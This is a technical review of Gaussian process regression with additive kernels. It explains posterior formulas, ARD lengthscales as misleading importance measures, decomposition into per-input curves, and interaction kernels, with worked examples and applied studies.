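# Interpretability of Gaussian process models with additive kernels

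## Gaussian process regression and why its predictions are hard to explain

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers use it to estimate an unknown function from a limited number of measurements. They start with a broad distribution and condition it on the data, which gives a prediction and its uncertainty for every input. Geostatisticians call the method kriging. How a GP generalises depends mostly on its kernel, the function that gives the prior covariance between the values at two inputs. The most common kernels multiply one factor for each input, so a user cannot see what any single input does in the fitted model. An additive kernel is a sum of terms that each depend on one or a few inputs, so the fitted function splits into parts that a person can plot. Researchers disagree on whether this restriction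 is the best way to make a GP explainable and on how much it reduces accuracy.

Many GPs serve as surrogates, which are models fitted to a limited number of runs of a slow or expensive process, such as a fluid-dynamics simulation or a laboratory experiment, and then used in its place. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, list the main uses as sampling the input space densely, trying out what-if changes, and running an optimiser that needs more evaluations than the real process allows. GPs suit this work well. Gramacy explains in *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Surrogates*, that people who run deterministic simulations liked that a GP's prediction passes exactly through the runs they already have, while its error bars widen between them. But an engineer exploring a design usually wants to learn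 how the inputs drive the output, and a surrogate can make this harder because, as Palar and colleagues point out, it adds a layer of assumptions and uncertainty between the engineer and a simulator that was already opaque.

### From prior to posterior

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian (normal) distribution. The random variables are the function's values $f(\mathbf{x})$, one for each possible input $\mathbf{x}$. Two things fix the distribution completely: a mean function, which users usually set to zero, and the kernel $k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')$. The standard choice of kernel is the squared exponential, which for a single input is

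$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function strays from its mean. The lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far the input must move before the function's values become nearly unrelated. At a distance of one lengthscale the correlation is 0.61, and at three lengthscales it is 0.01. Other kernels produce rougher or periodic functions. The choice of kernel matters a great deal, which is why two well-known GP software packages offer no default, according to Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook*.

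Measurements contain noise, so the model treats each observed output as $y_i = f(\mathbf{x}_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_n^2$. Suppose there are $n$ observations and a user wants the function's value at a new input $\mathbf{x}_*$. Under the prior, the $n$ observed outputs and the unknown value $f(\mathbf{x}_*)$ are jointly normal. The textbook formula for conditioning one part of a normal vector on the rest then gives the posterior, meaning the distribution once the data are known. Write $K$ for the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ for the vector of kernel values between $\mathbf{x}_*$ and each training input, and $\mathbf{y}$ for the observed outputs. The posterior of $f(\mathbf{x}_*)$ is normal, with mean and variance

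$$\bar f(\mathbf{x}_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \mathbb{V}[f(\mathbf{x}_*)] = k(\mathbf{x}_*,\mathbf{x}_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

Suppose there is a single observation, with output 2, and let $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 0.1$. One lengthscale from the observation, the predicted mean is $0.61 \times 2 / 1.1 \approx 1.1$, and the variance falls from 1 to about 0.67. Far away, $\mathbf{k}_*$ shrinks to zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance to 1. The variance formula does not contain $\mathbf{y}$, so the uncertainty depends on where the measurements lie but not on their values.

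### Fitting the kernel to data

The lengthscale, the signal variance and the noise variance are hyperparameters, and the user normally has no idea what they should be. The usual remedy is to choose the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed outputs after averaging over every function the prior allows. For a GP it has a closed form:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\, \mathbf{y}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12 \log\left|K+\sigma_n^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac n2 \log 2\pi.$$

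The first term rises as the model fits the data better. The second term falls as the kernel becomes more flexible, because a prior that covers many possible data sets has less density left for any one of them. The best hyperparameters balance the two terms, so no one has to set a penalty by hand.

In their book's chapter *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a GP with lengthscale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, then fixed the lengthscale at wrong values and re-optimised the other hyperparameters. With a lengthscale of 0.3, the estimated noise dropped to 0.00005, and the curve bent sharply to pass through neighbouring points. With a lengthscale of 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, and the model attributed most of the variation to noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true values than at either alternative. Each evaluation of the marginal likelihood requires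 factorising an $n \times n$ matrix, and the computation grows as $n^3$.

### Where the opacity comes from

A linear regression has one coefficient per input, and a reader can go down the list. A GP has nothing of the kind. Its posterior mean is

$$\bar f(\mathbf{x}_*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_*), \qquad \boldsymbol{\alpha} = (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

a weighted sum of $n$ kernel functions, each centred on one training point. The weights belong to training points and not to inputs. An engineer who fits 200 runs of a seven-input simulator gets 200 weights, and each weight depends on all 200 outputs through the inverse matrix, so it does not even describe its own run in isolation.

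With a single input this would hardly matter, because the user could plot the whole function. With several, the form of the kernel becomes decisive. The usual squared-exponential kernel for $D$ inputs has a separate lengthscale for each:

$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = \sigma_f^2 \times e^{-(x_1-x_1')^2/2\ell_1^2} \times e^{-(x_2-x_2')^2/2\ell_2^2} \times \cdots \times e^{-(x_D-x_D')^2/2\ell_D^2}.$$

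The kernel is a product of factors, one for each input. When $x_1$ changes, each of the $n$ terms in the posterior mean changes by its own factor, and the size of each term depends on the values of all the other inputs.

An example with two noise-free observations shows the consequence. Suppose a model has two inputs, with both lengthscales and the signal variance equal to 1, and the observed output is $+1$ at $(0,0)$ and $-1$ at $(0,3)$. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by 0.39 when $x_2$ is 0, raises it by 0.39 when $x_2$ is 3, and doesn't change it when $x_2$ is 1.5. The effect of $x_1$ therefore can't be stated without specifying $x_2$. The data contain no information about the effect of $x_1$, since both observations have $x_1 = 0$. The opposite effects come entirely from the kernel, which makes predictions return to the prior mean of zero away from the data.

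### Reading lengthscales as importance

The lengthscales are the only parameters in the model that are specific to each input, so users naturally read them as measures of relevance. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives each input its own lengthscale, learns all of them by maximising the marginal likelihood, and takes $1/\ell_j$ as the relevance of input $j$. ARD began with neural networks. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, recounts how the physicist David MacKay used it to win a 1993 energy-forecasting contest with roughly 150 entrants. It is still in everyday use. An astrophysics paper, *Spectral Signatures of Spinning Dust from Grain Ensembles in Diverse Environments* (2026), describes $1/\ell_j$ as a convenient measure of relative importance, alongside variance-based measures computed from a GP surrogate.

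A long lengthscale can indicate that an input has no effect. As $\ell_j$ grows without limit, the factor for input $j$ tends to 1 and the input drops out of the kernel. If an input has no effect, a short lengthscale adds flexibility without improving the fit, so the marginal likelihood rises as the lengthscale grows. Cai illustrates this with 120 noisy observations of a function of two inputs, only one of which affects the output. The fitted lengthscale was about 1.7 for the input that mattered and about 140 for the other. The prediction was almost flat when plotted against the input that had no effect.

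This is a favourable case, though, because the relevant input has a curved effect. A long lengthscale shows that the function hardly bends along an input, which is true both of an input with no effect and of one with a strong linear effect. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the slope of $f$ along input $j$ has prior variance $\sigma_f^2/\ell_j^2$, so a steep straight line is compatible with a very long lengthscale if the signal variance is also large.

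Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, tested how badly this misleads. They simulated an output as the sum of eight sine curves, one per input, plus noise. The curves differed in frequency, ranging from almost a straight line over the input's range to a full cycle. They gave every curve the same variance, so that all eight inputs mattered equally, and fitted a GP to each of 200 random data sets of 300 points. On average, the inverse lengthscales were far smaller for the nearly linear inputs than for the strongly curved ones. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis of the posterior predictive*, used the same design and found that ARD assigned near-zero relevance to half of the eight inputs.

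A GP can capture the importance of its inputs roughly correctly even when its lengthscales are misleading. When Piironen and Vehtari left out each input in turn and measured how much the predictions changed, the eight inputs came out about equally important. Paananen and colleagues proposed two measures that need less computation. One compares the predictive distributions before and after a small change to an input, and the other measures how much the predicted mean varies along an input. Both rated the eight inputs almost equally when the inputs were normally distributed. With uniform inputs, they still gave higher scores to the inputs with curved effects, but much less so than ARD did.

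Gramacy supplies a more realistic example, with the Friedman function, a standard test problem:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5.$$

All inputs lie between 0 and 1. Gramacy added two that don't affect the function, $x_6$ and $x_7$, then fitted a GP to 200 noisy points. The chapter reports $\theta_j = 2\ell_j^2$ instead of $\ell_j$, with an upper limit of 10 on the search. The table compares the fitted values with each input's share of the function's variance, calculated by integrating the formula over uniform, independent inputs.

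| Input | Effect | Fitted $\theta_j$ (two optimisers) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | curved | 1.7, 1.8 | 9% |
| $x_4$ | linear | 7.4, 9.0 | 35% |
| $x_5$ | linear | 10, 10 | 9% |
| $x_6$ | none | 10, 10 | 0 |
| $x_7$ | none | 8.9, 9.3 | 0 |

By the $1/\ell_j$ rule, $x_3$ would be more than twice as important as $x_4$, although $x_4$ accounts for nearly four times as much of the variance. The rule also cannot distinguish the linear input $x_5$ from the inert $x_6$. A wider search range might have separated these two, since both lengthscales hit the limit. It would not obviously help with $x_4$ and $x_7$, whose lengthscales lie inside the range and are close to each other. Gramacy correctly interprets a short lengthscale as a more "wiggly" effect.

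Lengthscales are also weakly identified, meaning that quite different values can give almost the same predictions. The table hints at this, since the two optimisers used the same data and likelihood but their values for $x_4$ differ by about a fifth. For a nearly linear effect, this follows from the slope formula, because the data mainly constrain the ratio of $\sigma_f$ to $\ell_j$. Hao Zhang proved a stronger result in 2004, which Cai reviews, for the exponential kernel $\sigma^2\exp(-d/\phi)$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs. If two pairs of values share the same ratio $\sigma^2/\phi$, no amount of data from within a bounded region can reliably distinguish them. The theorem covers the Matérn family, which includes the exponential kernel, but not the squared exponential, so it does not apply to every ARD model. Cai observes more broadly that two runs with nearly identical likelihoods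 and predictions can give visibly different lengthscales, though the ranking of inputs tends to be steadier than the values.

Even the ranking may depend on where the optimiser started, because the marginal likelihood can have several peaks. ARD also gives no cut-off between relevant and irrelevant inputs, and choosing one gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Cai kept three relevant inputs of decreasing strength and added inert ones until there were 40 inputs. The estimated relevance of the two strongest stayed clearly above the rest, but that of the weakest fell almost to the level of the inert inputs.

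Separate lengthscales are a poor explanation, but they can still be useful for prediction. On the Friedman data, they cut Gramacy's test error from 1.11 with a single shared lengthscale to 0.65. They are also a reasonable quick screen for inputs that might matter, as long as someone checks the inputs with long lengthscales for linear effects.

### Three things a user may want to know

Even if the lengthscales measured importance perfectly, a user would still have only one number per input, which would not show whether raising the input raises the output. "Explaining" a GP can mean at least three different things, and the Friedman function illustrates how they differ.

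An input's effect can be described in three ways. The first is the curve of the effect, which for $x_3$ is a parabola, lowest at 0.5 and 5 units higher at either end of the range. The second is the input's share of the variance, which researchers usually express as a Sobol index; for $x_3$ it is 9%. The third is the input's contribution to a particular prediction, for which many people use Shapley values. The $x_3$ term averages about 1.7 over its range, so relative to that average it lowers the prediction by 1.7 at $x_3 = 0.5$ and raises it by 3.3 at $x_3 = 1$. An input with a small share of the variance can therefore dominate an individual prediction, and the share doesn't show the direction or shape of the effect.

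The curve and the variance share are global explanations because they describe the model over its whole input range, while a contribution to one prediction is a local explanation. Palar and colleagues recommend using global explanations to find the dominant inputs and check that the surrogate behaves in a physically sensible way, and local ones to examine a failure, an anomaly or a promising design.

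All of these are easy to compute for $x_3$, which has its own term in the function, but not for $x_1$, whose effect depends on $x_2$. When $x_2$ is 0, the term $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)$ is zero for every $x_1$. When $x_2$ is 0.5, it rises steadily from 0 to 10 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. When $x_2$ is 1, it rises to 10 at the midpoint and falls back to zero. Drawing a single curve for $x_1$ therefore requires fixing $x_2$, averaging over it, or using a model that rules out such dependence. A GP with a product kernel allows this kind of dependence between every pair of inputs and among larger groups.

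### Generalized additive models

Statistics has long had a class of models that rules it out. In a generalized additive model (GAM), which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed, the prediction is a sum of one-input curves, possibly passed through a fixed transformation:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y]\big) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_D(x_D).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $g$ is a known link function, which is the identity for an ordinary continuous output or the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The data determine the shape of each $f_j$, which only has to be smooth. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes no prediction, so by convention each curve averages to zero over the data. The plot of $f_j$ then shows the effect of input $j$ on the scale of $g$ whatever the other inputs are, and the height of the curve at any point is that input's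 contribution to the prediction there. If the inputs are independent, the variances of the curves add up to the variance of their sum. GAMs are closely related to GPs because the smoothness penalty in the usual fitting method is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on each curve.

A GAM cannot represent any effect that depends on a combination of inputs. For the Friedman function with independent uniform inputs, the best sum of one-input curves captures about 92.5% of the variance. The remaining 7.5% comes from the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which a GAM cannot recover however much data it has.

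## The case for one curve per input

A GP takes the form of a GAM if its kernel is a sum of one-input kernels:

$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = k_1(x_1,x_1') + k_2(x_2,x_2') + \dots + k_D(x_D,x_D').$$

Each $k_j$ can be a squared exponential with its own signal variance and lengthscale. A function drawn from this prior is a sum of $D$ independent random curves, one per input. Researchers call the kernel first-order because each component depends on a single input.

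The main argument for accepting this restriction is that $D$ plots then show the whole model, without a separate explanation method that could misdescribe the fit. The restriction also lets the model learn from less data. If each of seven inputs can take ten values, an unrestricted function has ten million values on this grid, but 64 numbers determine a sum of seven curves: one overall level and nine differences for each input.

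A first-order kernel also avoids some of the spurious effects that a product kernel creates. With the settings from the earlier example and the same outputs, $+1$ at $(0,0)$ and $-1$ at $(0,3)$, it gives a flat curve for $x_1$ and attributes the whole difference to $x_2$. The standard deviation of the change in the $x_1$ curve between 0 and 1 falls only from 0.89 before the data are observed to 0.83 afterward, which correctly reflects that the data contain almost no information about $x_1$.

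### How the fit splits into curves

The split follows from the rule for conditioning a normal vector, which also gives ordinary GP predictions. Each observed output is a sum, $y_i = f_1(x_{i1}) + \dots + f_D(x_{iD}) + \varepsilon_i$. Under the prior, the components are independent of one another and of the noise, so only component $j$ contributes to the covariance between $y_i$ and the value of component $j$ at a new point. That covariance is $k_j$ evaluated at the two values of input $j$.

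Write $\mathbf{k}_{j*}$ for the vector of these covariances, one for each training point. Write $A = K_1 + \dots + K_D + \sigma_n^2 I$ for the covariance matrix of the observed outputs, where $K_j$ holds the values of $k_j$ between training points. Conditioning on the data gives each component a normal posterior, with mean and variance

$$\bar f_j(x_{*j}) = \mathbf{k}_{j*}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \mathbb{V}[f_j(x_{*j})] = k_j(x_{*j},x_{*j}) - \mathbf{k}_{j*}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{j*}.$$

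Cheng, Ramchandran and colleagues (2019), in *An additive Gaussian process regression model for interpretable non-parametric analysis*, use these two formulas to plot the components of their biomedical models. The same conditioning rule gives the covariance between two different components, $j$ and $l$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[f_j(x_{*j}),\, f_l(x_{*l})] = -\,\mathbf{k}_{j*}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{l*}.$$

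The prior covariance between them is zero, so only the correction due to the data remains.

All the components use the same weights $A^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, but component $j$ multiplies them only by kernel values for input $j$. It therefore depends on $x_j$ alone, and a user can plot it as a curve. One factorisation of $A$ is enough to compute all the curves.

The component means sum exactly to the GP's prediction, $\mathbf{k}_*^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, because the vectors $\mathbf{k}_{1*}, \dots, \mathbf{k}_{D*}$ sum to the vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ of the full kernel. This holds at every input, including far from the data.

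### Why the uncertainty bands do not add

The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts:

$$\mathbb{V}[f(\mathbf{x}_*)] = \sum_j \mathbb{V}[f_j(x_{*j})] + 2\sum_{j<l}\mathrm{Cov}[f_j(x_{*j}),\, f_l(x_{*l})].$$

Suppose a model has two inputs with signal variance 1 each and a single noise-free observation, $f(0,0) = 2$. At that point, each component has posterior mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the covariance between them is $-0.5$. The means add to 2. The variance of the sum is $0.5 + 0.5 + 2(-0.5) = 0$, because the value is known. Someone who added the two standard deviations from the plots would get a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 0.

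The measurement fixes the sum of the curves but not how much each contributes, so a total of 2 could be 1 plus 1 or 0.5 plus 1.5. More data cannot settle the split, and the width of a raw band therefore partly reflects a constant with no practical meaning. Centring each curve before computing its band, as in a GAM, is better because the band then describes the uncertainty in the curve's shape. Correlated inputs can make the shapes ambiguous as well. In either case, the error bar for a prediction has to come from the full variance formula.

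### Predicting a corner that nobody measured

A noise-free example with two inputs shows both the strength of a first-order kernel and its danger. Suppose that $f(0,0)=10$, $f(1,0)=13$ and $f(0,1)=14$, and that both one-input kernels have lengthscale 1 and signal variance 100. The model's curves take these values:

| | at 0 | at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of $f_1$ | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Posterior mean of $f_2$ | 4.75 | 8.75 |

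Each of the four values has a posterior standard deviation of 6.3, but the prediction for the unmeasured corner, $f(1,1) = 8.25 + 8.75 = 17$, has zero variance.

The reason is that every sum of one-input curves satisfies

$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0),$$

because both sides equal $f_1(1) + f_2(1)$. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 3 when $x_2$ is 0, so it must also add 3 when $x_2$ is 1. Every function that the prior allows obeys this rule, so once the three values on the right are known, only $13 + 14 - 10 = 17$ remains possible. The lengthscales and signal variances make no difference.

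Suppose that the two inputs reinforce each other and the true value is 22. The model's prediction is then wrong by 5, but its standard deviation is zero. Accounting for measurement noise raises the standard deviation only slightly. If each measurement has noise standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the standard deviation of the predicted function value at $(1,1)$ is at most $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma_n$. With $\sigma_n = 0.1$ that is 0.17, and the error is 29 times as large. More measurements with $x_1=0$ or $x_2=0$ would narrow the error bar without correcting the prediction.

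Measuring the fourth corner would reveal the problem, but the model can represent it only as noise. The best-fitting sum of two curves misses each of the four values by 1.25, and fitting by marginal likelihood would raise the estimated noise to account for this. An estimated noise level well above the known measurement error is therefore a warning that a first-order model has missed an interaction.

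Adding an interaction term, here a product kernel in both inputs with lengthscales of 1 and a signal variance of 25, restores the uncertainty. The prior now includes functions that break the four-corner rule, and the three measurements barely constrain how far the true function breaks it. The prediction at $(1,1)$ becomes 16.2 with a standard deviation of 3.8, so the true value of 22 is only 1.5 standard deviations away. The mean falls slightly below 17 because the product term pulls predictions towards the prior mean of zero. However, the signal variance of 25 is an assumption, and three corners are not enough to estimate it.

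When the true function is additive, the same rule allows accurate predictions far from the data. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011) demonstrated this in *Additive Gaussian Processes* with a function of two inputs that was the sum of two sine curves, one along each axis. They restricted the training points to a small L-shaped region. The test region contained a peak far from all of them. The additive GP recovered both sine curves and correctly predicted the peak. A GP with a squared-exponential product kernel would return to its prior mean there, because that kernel relates two points only if they are close in every input. A first-order kernel also relates distant points that share the value of one input, and the two arms of the L supplied those values.

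Duvenaud and colleagues used a kernel in this experiment that included an interaction term as well as first-order terms, with a separate variance for each order. Fitting these variances by marginal likelihood put most of the variance on the first-order terms, which is more impressive than if the kernel had assumed additivity. Still, the model learned that the function was additive only from data in the L-shaped region, and those data would not have shown an interaction that appeared only near the distant peak.

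How often real functions are close to additive is an empirical question. Duvenaud and colleagues suggest that the price of a house or car is roughly a sum of prices for individual features, such as a sun-roof, plus parts that depend jointly on a few features, such as a house's size and building materials. On benchmark data, dropping such joint parts from the model reduces accuracy slightly in some cases and greatly in others.

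### What users have read off the curves

Brealy, Bull and colleagues (2026), in *On Additive Gaussian Processes for Wind Farm Power Prediction*, applied first-order kernels to a year of ten-minute records from a working wind farm. Each turbine leaves a wake of slower, disturbed air behind it, so a turbine's output depends on whether others stand upwind. They first removed periods when operators had limited, stopped or boosted the turbines. They then fitted one model for a turbine on the western edge, one for a turbine on the eastern edge, and one for the whole farm, each to 5,000 rows chosen to cover all wind directions. The inputs were the wind speed and the sine and cosine of the wind direction. They inferred the direction from the way the turbines were facing.

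The direction curves agreed with what engineers know about wakes. Direction's contribution to power was highest in southwesterly winds for the western turbine and in easterly winds for the eastern turbine. In both cases, the wind reaches the turbine before passing through the rest of the farm. For the farm as a whole, southeasterly winds were best and northwesterly winds worst, which Brealy and colleagues found plausible given the confidential layout. Direction mattered much less than speed in all three models.

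This is a reasonable check that the curves can recover a known effect, but the additive form produced part of the pattern. Brealy and colleagues note that predicted power rises with wind speed in a similar way in all directions. A first-order kernel guarantees this on the transformed scale they used for power, so it is not evidence about the turbines. The four-corner rule also constrains the direction effect, because direction enters as two separate inputs, its sine and cosine. The effects of northeasterly and southwesterly winds must have the same sum as those of northwesterly and southeasterly winds, which the physics of a wind farm does not require. An interaction between the sine and cosine would remove this constraint, and the user could still plot the combined effect around a compass. The study reports no prediction errors, so it does not show how much either restriction matters.

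Medical researchers have used additive GPs for longitudinal studies, which measure the same people repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues built LonGP for such studies. It has components for age, time since a disease event, and categories such as sex or country. It can also fit a separate age curve for each group or person. This is technically an interaction, but it can still be drawn on an ordinary plot with one line per group. LonGP starts with differences between individuals and adds one covariate at a time, along with its permitted interactions, as long as cross-validated predictions improve enough.

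Cheng and colleagues tested this search on 100 simulated data sets from each of five additive models. LonGP recovered exactly the right model in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the model's complexity. It included the disease-related term for 97% of the data sets with such an effect and for only 1 of the 300 without one. The simulated data came from the same family of models that LonGP searches, so it will probably do worse in practice.

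Cheng and colleagues then reanalysed 1,538 blood proteins from 11 children who developed type 1 diabetes and 10 who did not. For each protein, they looked for a change around seroconversion, the point at which doctors first detect the antibodies that usually precede the disease. They found such a change in 47 proteins, including prosaposin, for which age explained 25% of the variance and time from seroconversion 5.5%. The plots showed prosaposin falling with age in all the children but settling at a higher level after seroconversion in those who became ill. The original analysis of these data, which used quadratic curves in age and ignored the date of seroconversion, found no significant difference for this protein. A component with its own time axis can thus reveal a small effect that a much larger one would otherwise hide. Because the study included only 21 children, the 47 proteins are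 candidates for further study, as Cheng and colleagues say.

A successor, *lgpr* (Timonen, Mannerström and colleagues, 2019), replaces the step-by-step search with a single fit of the full model. It calculates how much of the variance is due to noise and divides the rest among the components in proportion to how much each one varies over the data. The groups' deviations from the shared curve also now sum to zero at every age, so with two groups the shared curve is the average of the two groups' curves and the deviations are mirror images. This removes an ambiguity about which component should carry the common trend.

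On simulated data with a disease effect, lgpr classified 81% of covariates correctly as relevant or irrelevant, compared with 65% for LonGP, and took about a fifth of the time. Without a disease effect, the figures were 87% and 75%. Because LonGP tends to select few covariates, Timonen and colleagues used a selection threshold for this comparison that differed from lgpr's default. The size of the gap depends partly on that threshold.

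Their reanalysis of the diabetes proteins shows how much a component can depend on modelling decisions. lgpr linked 38 proteins to the disease when they assumed that its effect had the same size in every affected child, and 66 when they let the size vary between children. Only 20 proteins were on both lists. For one protein, letting the size vary raised the disease component's share of the variance from 3% to 25%, and the second model attributed the effect mainly to four children. Varying effects are medically plausible, and in simulations, modelling them improved the detection of effects that only some patients had. But although each model produces clear curves, their error bands do not include the uncertainty about which model to use.

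Wu, Jongerling and Mulder (2026) have since used the group coding from lgpr outside medicine. In *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects*, they studied the test scores of 434 children and the IQs of their mothers. One component described the average relationship, and another the difference between mothers who had and had not completed high school. They found very strong evidence that scores rise with the mother's IQ, and no evidence that either the average relationship or the difference between the groups is curved.

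### Deciding which inputs need a curve

With many inputs, a user wants to know which of the plots matter and which show a genuine curve. Lengthscales cannot settle this, and Cai points to additive models as a way around the problem. The solution is to split each component into a straight line and a remainder:

$$f_j(x_j) = \beta_j x_j + g_j(x_j),$$

where $g_j$ contains no linear trend over the data. If the line and the remainder have separate prior variances, the data can remove either one. An input then has no effect, a linear effect or a nonlinear effect.

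Wu and colleagues apply this split to a first-order GP and measure the evidence for each part with a Bayes factor, the probability density of the data under the full model divided by the density under a model without that part. On a logarithmic scale, positive values favour keeping the part, and by a common convention values above 5 count as very strong evidence. Computing each density separately would require a new fit for every part of every input. Wu and colleagues instead compare the prior and posterior of each effect's size at or near zero, which needs only one fit. In simulations, this shortcut agreed well with direct calculation until the evidence became very strong, when it understated the evidence but still favoured the right model.

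Wu and colleagues tested the method on a standard data set about the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. Three of nine inputs had strong evidence for a linear effect: body mass index, blood pressure and a measure of triglycerides. None had evidence for a nonlinear effect, although for several inputs the Bayes factor was so close to neutral that the data gave little evidence either way. They also fitted a GP with ARD to the same data, which ranked age above blood pressure. Their own analysis gave a log Bayes factor of 5.9 for the linear effect of blood pressure, and negative values for both the linear and nonlinear parts of the age effect.

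*Bayesian Smoothing and Feature Selection using Variational Automatic Relevance Determination* (Liu, Saha and Liang, 2024) introduces VARD, a faster method that gives each input a definite label. VARD builds the curves from splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, instead of the usual GP kernels. The model is still an additive GP because the spline coefficients have normal priors. For each input, VARD learns one prior variance for the straight-line part of the curve and one for the remainder, and either variance can reach exactly zero. A line stays in the model only if adding it to the current fit would reduce the sum of squared errors by more than a threshold, which the user sets by cross-validation.

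Earlier methods for sparse additive models had trouble assigning these labels. One of them, GAMSEL, controls selection with a single penalty that also affects the smoothness of every curve, so one highly oscillating effect can make the other curves wiggly. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 observations of 1,200 inputs, of which three had nonlinear effects, three had linear effects and the rest had none. Averaged over 100 data sets, VARD labelled all six relevant inputs correctly and wrongly assigned an effect to about one of the other 1,194. GAMSEL, with the penalty that minimised its cross-validation error, wrongly assigned an effect to more than 200. VARD also did well with 30 inputs that all had pairwise correlations of 0.7. The simulated functions were all exactly additive, so these results don't show how interactions affect the labels.

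Labelling an input's effect as zero, linear or nonlinear can hide how close the decision was. He and Wand (2022), in *Bayesian Generalized Additive Model Selection Including a Fast Variational Option*, estimate the probabilities that the linear and nonlinear parts of each effect belong in the model. They call an effect zero if neither probability exceeds a cut-off, linear if only the linear part's probability does, and nonlinear otherwise. The user can see which inputs lie near the cut-off, but has to choose the cut-off.

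Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both analysed the same 11 continuous inputs in the Boston Housing data, a standard test set of real house prices in 506 districts. Their results agree on nine of the inputs. Seven have nonlinear effects, including the property-tax rate, for which Wu and colleagues found strong evidence of a curve and none of a linear trend. The ratio of pupils to teachers has a linear effect, and the age of the housing has no effect. The analyses differ on land zoned for large plots and on a measure of racial composition. VARD dropped both inputs, but Wu and colleagues found that both had strong linear effects. However, Liu and colleagues also took logarithms of two inputs and included two others that Wu and colleagues left out. One of those two is a measure of access to highways, which could account for the difference if it overlaps with the disputed inputs.

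## The case for including interactions and letting the data weigh them

A user who chooses a first-order kernel rules out every interaction before looking at the data. Some researchers prefer a kernel that also contains interactions, with weights set by hand or by maximizing the marginal likelihood. If the function is nearly additive, the user can still plot each input's effect as a curve. If it isn't, the model can represent the interactions instead of treating them as noise.

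### From flexible to additive in steps

Plate (1999), in *Accuracy Versus Interpretability in Flexible Modeling*, proposed an early version of this idea that left the choice to the user. The method fits a series of GPs to the same data, starting with a completely flexible model and forcing each later one to be more additive. The user then compares the test error and the degree of non-additivity across the series. If the error hardly changes, interactions matter little and the additive model is a safe choice. If it rises steeply, one-input curves would leave out something important.

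Plate's kernel, as Duvenaud and colleagues describe it, combines the first-order terms with a single product over all the inputs. With weights $a$ and $b$, it has the form

$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = a\sum_{j=1}^{D} k_j(x_j,x_j') + b\prod_{j=1}^{D} k_j(x_j,x_j').$$

Setting $b$ to zero gives a GAM. Plate also adapted the usual GAM plots to show each input's overall effect, which inputs take part in interactions, and how strong those interactions are. But the kernel uses one product term for all interactions, so its weight $b$ does not show whether only one pair of inputs interacts or all of them do.

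### One variance for each order

Duvenaud and colleagues filled in the orders between these two extremes. Write $z_i$ for $k_i(x_i,x_i')$, the one-input kernel for input $i$. Their kernel is

$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = \sigma_1^2\sum_i z_i + \sigma_2^2\sum_{i<j} z_iz_j + \sigma_3^2\sum_{i<j<l} z_iz_jz_l + \dots + \sigma_D^2\, z_1z_2\cdots z_D.$$

With four inputs, the fitted function has four components that depend on one input, six that depend on two, four that depend on three, and one that depends on all four. Each order has its own variance parameter, and maximising the marginal likelihood sets these parameters together with the lengthscales.

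If only $\sigma_1^2$ is above zero, the model is a GAM. If only $\sigma_D^2$ is above zero, the kernel is a product of one factor per input, which for squared-exponential factors is the ordinary squared-exponential kernel with a separate lengthscale for each input. The user therefore doesn't have to choose between these two standard models in advance.

This replaces Plate's visible trade-off with an automatic one, which can make the model harder to interpret. The marginal likelihood doesn't measure readability, so fitting by it can shift variance from curves to a six-input term for a gain in fit that a user would gladly have given up. With Plate's series, the user could see how small that gain was.

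One variance per order also keeps the number of parameters small. Eight inputs have 255 possible components, but the kernel has only eight order variances. In the group's example script, *additive demo*, each one-input kernel also has a lengthscale and a signal variance, for a total of 24 parameters. The signal variances make the order variances harder to interpret, because doubling every signal variance doubles the first-order part of the kernel but multiplies the third-order part by eight. To compare orders, a user has to add up the prior variances of all the terms in each order instead of looking at $\sigma_n^2$ alone.

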